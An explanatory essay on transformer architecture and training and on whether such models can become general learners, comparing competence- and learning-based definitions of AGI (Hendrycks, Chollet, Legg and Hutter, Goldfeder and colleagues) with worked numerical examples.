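# Whether transformers can become general learners, and how that differs from being generally intelligent

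## What a transformer is and where its learning takes place

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, using an operation called attention, which lets each position use information from the others. Like any neural network, it is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers set by training it on examples. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly all leading AI systems now use it or a close variant, from chatbots to the models that have begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

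Some people who work on transformers expect that, with enough data and computation, the design will lead to a machine that can learn anything a person can. Others think the design is missing something. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which parts of a transformer change with experience, and when. The weights, for instance, change a great deal during training but normally stay fixed afterwards.

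### How the network works

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Its network turned each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and added a second vector that encoded the token's position in the sequence, because attention alone does not account for word order.

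Attention is the step at which information moves between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three new ones, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it by three matrices of weights. Roughly, the query represents what a position needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value what it passes on. (This is a mnemonic. All three are lists of numbers, and training settles what they come to represent.) The network takes the dot product of one position's query with every key, that is, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives a score for each position. It then turns the scores into shares that sum to one and uses the shares to average the values. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

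$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax is the function that produces the shares: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.

In the three-token sequence "the cat slept", the query at "slept" might be (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys might be (0, 0, 0, 0) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "slept". The dot products are then 0, 4 and 2. Each key has four numbers, so we divide by √4 to get 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the output at "slept" would be 0.09 × 10 + 0.67 × 20 + 0.24 × 30 = 21.5. Two thirds of the weight falls on "cat", which is useful if later layers have to identify who slept.

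The original network ran eight of these operations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that a position could draw on several kinds of information at once. A small feed-forward network then transformed each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six such layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the writing half and made it far deeper. After the last layer, another softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

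Much of the transformer's advantage came from how well it used hardware. The recurrent networks that dominated until then computed each state from the one before, so a thousand tokens took a thousand successive steps. An attention layer needs the same number of successive steps however long the text is. During training the whole text is available, so the network can predict each token from the ones before it in a single pass. A mask prevents the network from using the token it is trying to predict by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems with a fraction of the usual training computation.

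In use, the model has no finished text to process, so it has to produce tokens one at a time and add each one to its input. Long inputs also require a lot of computation. The network compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The first and broadest stage of training, pretraining, consists of prediction alone. Developers run a very large body of text through the network and keep adjusting the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, which for N tokens is

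$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigned it probability 1 would have a loss of zero. No model will reach zero, because text is not fully predictable, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives rare real figures for loss, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to about 47 percent. That looks like a small gain for such a large change in ability, and Pachocki stresses that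 it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

After pretraining, a model continues text, and developers train it further to make it useful. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The earlier form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a second model that imitates human raters' preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, sets the reward at 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the "reasoning models" of 2024 to 2026, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

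The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version called group relative policy optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, say eight. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and nothing changes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this lack of reward as particularly severe in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. The method can therefore strengthen abilities a model already shows occasionally, but it has trouble when the model never succeeds. It also gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model reached it by a lucky guess or by sound reasoning.

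### The leading systems of late 2026

The strongest publicly released models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and direct hundreds of subordinate agents. It scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that operates a computer through its screen, scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model of that name as Google's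 strongest, with particular strength in cybersecurity and long tasks.

The exact designs of these models are not public. OpenAI's announcement mentions pretraining and reinforcement learning but not the architecture. Anthropic did not disclose the architecture or the number of weights of Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found little in Google's 14-page card for a sibling of Carbon beyond the usual data sources and typical methods. The claim that the leading closed models are transformers is therefore an inference, though a well-founded one, from what the companies have said about other models and from models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's downloadable models are transformers, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Watkins and colleagues,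 2025). So is DeepSeek's current flagship. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its size as 1.6 trillion weights, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, because the network routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. This arrangement, called a "mixture of experts", is now common.

### Where experience can go

Suppose an insurer hires a new employee to handle claims and, on the same day, assigns a language model to the same job. Over the first month, both will encounter a few hundred cases, a thick manual, a supervisor's opinions, and some local oddities that nobody has written down.

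On the first morning the model is ahead of the employee, because its weights already hold English, spreadsheet formulas and the general shape of insurance law. They hold almost nothing about this insurer, and ordinary use will not add it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives the example of chatbots that seem to remember their users. The program stores the details in a separate database and looks them up, while the weights stay frozen. A correction from the supervisor doesn't change the weights either. The insurer could pay for further training on its own files, or for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights on top of the frozen ones. The article compares low-rank adaptation to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn it into a motorcycle manual. Both methods change the model in occasional batches,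 whereas the employee changes a little every day. Training on new material can also damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The second place is the context, the text or other input that the model has available while it produces an answer. The manual, the supervisor's e-mails and ten worked cases can all go in, and the model may handle the eleventh case better because of them, which is called in-context learning. It takes effect at once and needs no training run, but the context has limited space. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, perhaps 750,000 English words. If each day's files and messages came to 100,000 tokens, the context would be full after ten working days, halfway through the month. A new session starts with the same weights and an empty context.

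Information that has to outlast the context goes into the harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls. When the context filled up, older harnesses replaced it with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context to the next, and earlier contexts remain searchable.

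Such a store could hold much of what the employee learns in a month. One line in a note can record that a particular garage always bills towing twice. The model could even write a small program that checks invoices for this, which would be close to a skill stored outside the weights and would work every time. A sense for which claims seem suspicious is harder to store. The employee develops it over many cases and may be unable to put it into words, while the model can draw only on what it wrote down or what a later search happens to find, and must read that again each time. The harness has better recall, since it can keep every e-mail word for word, which no employee can do.

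### Architecture, objective, scale and system

A claim that "transformers cannot do this" or that "language models will soon do that" may be about any of four things. The architecture is the layout of the network. The objective is what the network is trained to do, such as predict the next token or get a sum right. Scale is the amount of computation, data and weights. The system is what people use, which is the model together with its harness, tools and safeguards. A conclusion about one of these may not hold for the others, and recent models show that each can vary widely while the rest stay roughly the same.

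Google's DiffusionGemma has the architecture of an ordinary language model, Gemma 4, with attention altered to run in both directions. According to NVIDIA's model catalogue, it produces blocks of 256 tokens in parallel by diffusion, a process of repeated refinement, rather than writing one token after another. An objection to next-token prediction may therefore not apply to transformers in general. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that instead keeps the usual pretraining and reinforcement learning but changes the architecture. It replaces three out of every four attention layers with "linear attention", for which computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The report estimates that a million-token context takes about a quarter of the memory and computation that standard attention would need. If the demands of long contexts turned out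 to be a fatal weakness of the plain transformer, models of this kind might well avoid it.

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion weights, and trained both on almost the same amount of text. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, but it comes close to the larger one on reasoning problems if it can generate more reasoning text. Model size evidently matters more for some abilities than for others, and extra computation during use can make up part of the difference.

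A system can change without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in cybersecurity and biology, so testing only Fable would underestimate what the underlying model can do in those areas. Published results can also combine the effects of the model and the software around it. For example, OpenAI's figure of 1.9 times faster task completion on a web benchmark reflects both GPT-6 Astra and an updated Codex harness.

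Outside such pairs, the four tend to change at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell which of them sped up progress. OpenAI's loss figures help a little. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. An outsider in 2025 could reasonably have argued that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but would have been wrong to infer that its systems had stalled too. The loss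 began to fall again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

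## General intelligence, general learners and the view that nothing is general

The insurer that put a language model to work on claims might want to know how many of the office's jobs the model can already do, and how quickly it could learn one that it can't. Some people would call the model generally intelligent if it did well on either measure, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other. So when someone predicts that transformers will or won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), it matters which of these abilities they mean.

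Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Proposed tests also vary. A machine passes the "employment test" of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson if it can do the jobs people get paid for. It passes the "robot student test" if it can enrol at a university and earn a degree. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published after two technology executives declared that AGI had arrived, lists more than a dozen such proposals and concludes that none is generally accepted.

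### General intelligence as competence

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition in the competence sense, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts only performance, so a system could in principle qualify by learning every job during training and never learning anything again. That may be hard in practice, because much paid work consists of getting to know a particular client, machine or body of code, which nobody can do in advance. "Most" is also vague, since it could mean most occupations or most of the wages paid. The work that people will pay for also changes as machines take over parts of it, so a tester would have to keep adding benchmarks. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore reject the definition as impossible to assess. OpenAI itself now puts less weight on the term, according to heise online's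 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many kinds of tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and divided each into narrower tasks adapted from tests for people. A system scoring the full 100 would count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

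| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
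| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". By contrast, people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do fairly well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this older literature. An examiner can safely assume that a person who has mastered calculus will remember the examination the next day. GPT-5 has full marks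 in mathematics and none for remembering anything new, so a short battery of tests that works well for people may reveal much less about a machine.

The zero for memory storage is the most disputed number in the table. Testers would ask the model, for instance, for an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or for a balance sheet in a format it discussed with the user earlier in the week. A model with a long context or a search tool can often do this, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness and hides it. They argue that long contexts are expensive and aren't enough for work that builds up over weeks. They suggest that real storage might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights from experience.

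*A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a score of zero is unsurprising if the testers disable external tools, and doubts that every AGI would need full marks. The objection about tools is a good one if the test is meant to judge the whole system, including the harness that supplies memory and tools. The insurer won't mind whether its model remembers which garage bills towing twice or looks it up in a file. The objection is weaker for knowledge that nobody can put into a file. The zero is best read as a result about the model alone. It doesn't show that a product built on GPT-5 could recall nothing from last week.

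The total is also less informative than it looks. If we doubled the weight of memory storage to 20 points and shrank the other nine abilities to fit, GPT-5's total would fall only from 57 to about 51. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If we took that comparison literally and scored each model by its lowest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. They acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

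Learning counts for little in this scheme. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", is worth one. GPT-5 scored zero on both. The other 89 points mostly reward what a model can already do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't settle whether a system may pass by performing well only when someone prompts it.

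Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have published no later scores. In August 2026 their project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out by then. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that ordinary engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Even with full marks on everything else, such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage.

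Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also divided general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They proposed a protocol for measuring AI systems against human abilities.

### General intelligence as learning

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, and that the range of things one could ask of them was open-ended. They did most of those things badly, but on this view a system's level of intelligence is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent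 system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. His objection is to what the models need to become capable, so listing more of their abilities would not answer it.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had already argued that common definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, points out that we call a child intelligent because of how well it learns, though it can do little, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. AI engineers routinely separate the two. A model with frozen weights can do skilled work without learning from it, and a model in training can learn a great deal without doing any useful work. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler distinguished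 "general learning" from "universal competence". The distinction matters for forecasts because many separate AI services could together cover most kinds of work before anyone had built a single agent that learns them all.

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, turned the learning sense into a measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone says little about intelligence, since a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The full formula includes weights for the value of each task and for different courses of training. Without these it has roughly this form:

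$$\text{intelligence}\approx\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts the task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training covered. It is zero if the simplest solution to the training examples also solves the test, so a system gets no credit for memorized answers.

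Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 10 units of priors (these numbers are invented). One needs 20 units of experience and scores 0.45/30 = 0.015. The other needs 890 units and scores 0.45/900 = 0.0005. By Chollet's measure, the first is thirty times as intelligent at this task. The denominator, priors plus experience, is hard to calculate for a language model because only information relevant to the task should count. We could treat pretraining as part of the model's experience or as the source of its priors, and the sum would be the same, but nobody knows how to measure how much of a trillion weights is relevant to a task such as handling insurance claims.

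Chollet went on to co-found ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests in this spirit. ARC Prize now defines AGI, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is easier to apply than the formula because it replaces abstract units with human performance. ARC Prize controls for priors by building its puzzles only from basic concepts that everyone has, and it measures experience by counting the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on most levels of the latest test, but ARC Prize does not regard it as an AGI because the games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended. The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh actions against computation, so it is unclear whether a system that used few actions but a great deal of computation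 would count as efficient.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. People then wanted an AI that could do everything, and pretraining seemed likely to produce one because more of it made models better at almost everything at once. Sutskever said a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and make up for it by learning continually.

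Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as an extremely able 15-year-old who is eager to become a programmer or a doctor but still knows very little. Its makers would release it before it had learned a trade, and a period of trial and error would follow. Patel contrasted this with the charter's idea of a finished mind that can do every job, and Sutskever agreed that the aim was a mind that can learn to do every job. No single person meets the charter's standard either, and we don't normally conclude that a good surgeon lacks general intelligence just because they would be of little use as a patent lawyer.

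### Two invented systems

A hypothetical example shows how far the two senses can diverge. An office has 100 kinds of task and two systems to do them. System F scores 90 percent on 80 of the tasks and 10 percent on the other 20, and it never improves. System L starts at 30 percent on every task but reaches 90 percent on any of them after 50 hours of practice.

On the first day F averages (80 × 90 + 20 × 10)/100 = 74 percent, against 30 percent for L. F is much closer to AGI if AGI is defined by competence, but L is the better learner. If the office mainly needs one of the 20 tasks that F is bad at, L is ahead from the first hour and reaches 90 percent in little more than a working week, while F never rises above 10 percent.

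L takes longer to overtake F across the whole office. If it practises one task after another, it gains 60 points on each, which raises its average over the 100 tasks by 0.6 points. It passes F after 74 tasks, or 3,700 hours, which is close to two years of full-time work. This assumes that L keeps what it has learned. If each new task wiped out the one before, its average would never rise above 30.6 percent, so a fast learner that forgets is of limited use as a general worker. The office could get around this by training 100 copies of L, each on a different task. Together the copies would score 90 percent on every task within 50 hours, but each would be a specialist, still scoring 30 percent on the other 99 tasks.

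Current language models with frozen weights resemble F, but they also partly resemble L because they can learn from the context for as long as it lasts.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

The most ambitious attempt at a definition covers competence and learning in one number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

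$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

π (pi) is the agent, any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts twice as much as one with an 11-bit program. Υ (upsilon), the agent's intelligence, is the sum of these weighted rewards over all environments in *E*.

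A toy example shows how learning affects the score. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two doors and ten turns. In the first, the left door gives a reward of 0.1 every turn and the right door gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. If the environments' programs are 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that always opens the left door collects 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for a score of 0.125. An agent that starts with the left door and switches if it finds nothing collects 1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.153. An agent that knew beforehand which door had the reward would score 0.156. The switching agent scores less than this only because it uses one turn in the second environment to find out that the left door is empty.

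So the measure rewards having the right answer from the start and deducts whatever an agent loses while learning, which fits the competence sense. But the two environments look identical until the agent has opened a door, so no agent could know the right answer in advance. Over a wide enough range of environments, an agent can only do well by finding out which one it is in, which fits the learning sense. Which sense dominates depends on how long each environment keeps giving reward. Suppose that L improves steadily over its 50 hours, and that we count a percentage score as reward per hour. If each task lasts *H* hours, F collects 0.74*H* on average, and L collects 0.9*H* − 15 once *H* is more than 50. The two are equal at about 94 hours, so F would be rated more intelligent in shorter tasks and L in longer ones.

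Under this measure, the agent starts afresh in each environment, so forgetting one task while learning another can lower its score only if a single environment contains both. No program can compute *K* for every environment, and its value depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged practical problems in turning the definition into a test, and Goldfeder and colleagues count these against it.

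### The argument that humans are not general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the competence definitions and also object to calling fast learners "general". They argue that human intelligence, the usual model for AGI, is specialized, because evolution made people good at what their survival required. Walking through a crowded room feels easy to people but is hard for machines, and the reverse is true of chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and that we overlook such limits because everyone we compare ourselves with shares them.

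The chess example supports less than they want it to. It shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but level and generality are separate dimensions, as Agüera y Arcas pointed out. Millions of people do learn chess, a game humans did not evolve to play. Their other example, bat echolocation, is more relevant because it concerns the range of things people can learn, but some blind people do learn to find their way by the echoes of tongue clicks.

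A more general argument comes from the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics, which state that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have 8 possible settings, and the lamp is either on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. A learner sees what the lamp does in 6 of the settings and has to predict the other 2. Four wirings fit what it has seen, because the lamp could be on or off in each of the remaining settings. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both settings right in one of these wirings, one right in two of them, and neither right in the fourth. On average it gets half right, the same as tossing a coin. This holds for every learner and every set of observations.

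Wolpert and Macready proved a version for optimization in 1997, where the task is to search for the best of many options:

$$\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

Here *f* is a possible problem, which assigns a value to each option. $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any two search methods, *m* is the number of different options each has tried, and $d_m$ is the list of values a method has found. The equation means that, summed over all problems, the two methods are equally likely to find any given list, including lists with very good values. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no AI can be good at everything computable. They also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero.

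The theorems depend on counting every possible problem equally, but problems in the real world are not equally likely. Most of the 256 wirings are arbitrary lists that no electrician would install. If the lamp in all six observed settings was on exactly when the first switch was up, most people would expect the pattern to continue, and with real lamps they would nearly always be right. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*. Nearly all possible data sets are patternless, because there are too few short programs to produce them. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Data from the real world, however, usually have short descriptions.

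Goldblum and colleagues then showed that neural networks share this preference for simplicity. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, which means they had found regularities in that data. Language models gave higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, even before training, when their weights were random. A learner does need an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. But a single broad bias towards simplicity may work for physics, grammar and insurance fraud, and the theorems don't rule that out. They also don't apply to the Legg and Hutter measure, since it gives more weight to simple environments.

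The argument from resources still holds after this reply, but its weakness is the assumption that tasks have nothing in common, so that effort spent on one doesn't help with the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure, but note that it can also hurt when they require conflicting changes to the same weights. How often each happens has to be found by experiment. They also cite mixture-of-experts models as evidence that a network handles many tasks best when its parts specialize. That may be right, but the user of such a model still gets one system that can do many things.

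### LeCun, Hassabis and superhuman adaptable intelligence

Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, led AI research at Meta for years. In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answered that a real brain has limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a vanishingly small fraction of the problems that exist.

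A rough count supports the view that nothing is general. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million dots, each black or white, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those pictures into two classes. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Even at a generous 32 bits per connection, there could be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the ways of sorting has more than 300,000. Almost every conceivable way of sorting the pictures is therefore beyond any human being.

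This doesn't seem to be a problem for Hassabis, because nearly all of those classifications are random lists with no rule behind them, which nobody could have a reason to learn. A laptop also has finite memory, and we still call it a general-purpose computer. The weakness in Hassabis's position is that being comparable to a Turing machine guarantees so little. A system that could learn anything given unlimited time might still need a million years to learn bookkeeping. Learning also requires finding the right program from a few examples, which is different from being able to run any program. LeCun's side is right that nothing is universal, but Hassabis is right that "general" has never had to mean universal. We can't work out from either point how many useful things a given machine can learn in a month.

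This is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They describe the idea as closest to Chollet's, but without the word "general" or the use of human performance as the benchmark. L would do better than F by this standard but would still fall short, since reaching 90 percent on an office task is not superhuman. They also expect specialized systems to get the best results, and doubt that an AI that had to fold laundry as well as predict protein shapes would match one built only for proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The leading language models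 of late 2026 fit this part of the argument poorly, because a single model can now operate a computer, write software and help prove new theorems.

Two parts of the proposal need more work. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, though they mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Speed is also a poor measure by itself, because a model trained on thousands of similar tasks will seem to learn a new one in minutes when it is mostly reusing what it learned in pretraining. Chollet dealt with this problem by putting priors in the denominator of his measure of intelligence. Anyone who tests a transformer for adaptability will also have to account for prior learning, either by estimating it or by finding tasks unlike anything in the training data.

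## The case that large sequence models become general learners

What a model learned in pretraining makes it harder to measure how fast the model picks up something new, but some researchers think it is also the source of the model's ability to learn. They argue that a model that predicts data well can compress it well, and that very good compression requires finding the rules that produced the data. If the data come from enough different sources, no fixed set of rules will fit all of it, and the model has to learn how to learn by working out from the context which rules apply.

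On this view, a model can become a general learner just by learning to predict the next token on enough varied data, with no special machinery for learning. The link between prediction and compression is proven for any model. The rest of the argument depends partly on theorems about ideal predictors and partly on evidence from real networks, which are far from ideal.

### Prediction and compression

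Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits so that a receiver can recover it exactly. Likely messages should get short codes and unlikely ones long codes. If a model gives message *x* the probability *p*(*x*), the ideal length is

$$\text{length in bits}=-\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose a sequence of 100 symbols alternates between A and B. A model that hasn't detected the pattern gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, so it needs one bit to encode each symbol and 100 bits for the whole sequence. A model that gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 every time needs 0.0145 bits per symbol, or 1.45 bits in total. If the pattern broke once, however, the second model would need 6.6 bits for that symbol alone, because it had given it a probability of only 0.01.

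A method called arithmetic coding gets almost exactly these lengths in practice. Suppose the model always gives A a probability of 3/4 and B 1/4, and the message is AAB. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, keeps a part proportional to its probability: 0 to 0.75 for the first A, 0 to 0.5625 for the second, and then the top quarter of that, 0.4219 to 0.5625, for B. The sender then transmits the four bits 0111, which stand for the range from 0.4375 to 0.5, because that range lies wholly inside the final interval. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps to recover the message. The ideal length is 2.83 bits, and the overhead stays below two bits however long the message is.

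*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss developers minimize in pretraining is this same code length, averaged over tokens. Pretraining therefore makes a model a better compressor, even when compression isn't the goal. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), transformers trained on fairly modest hardware compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip.

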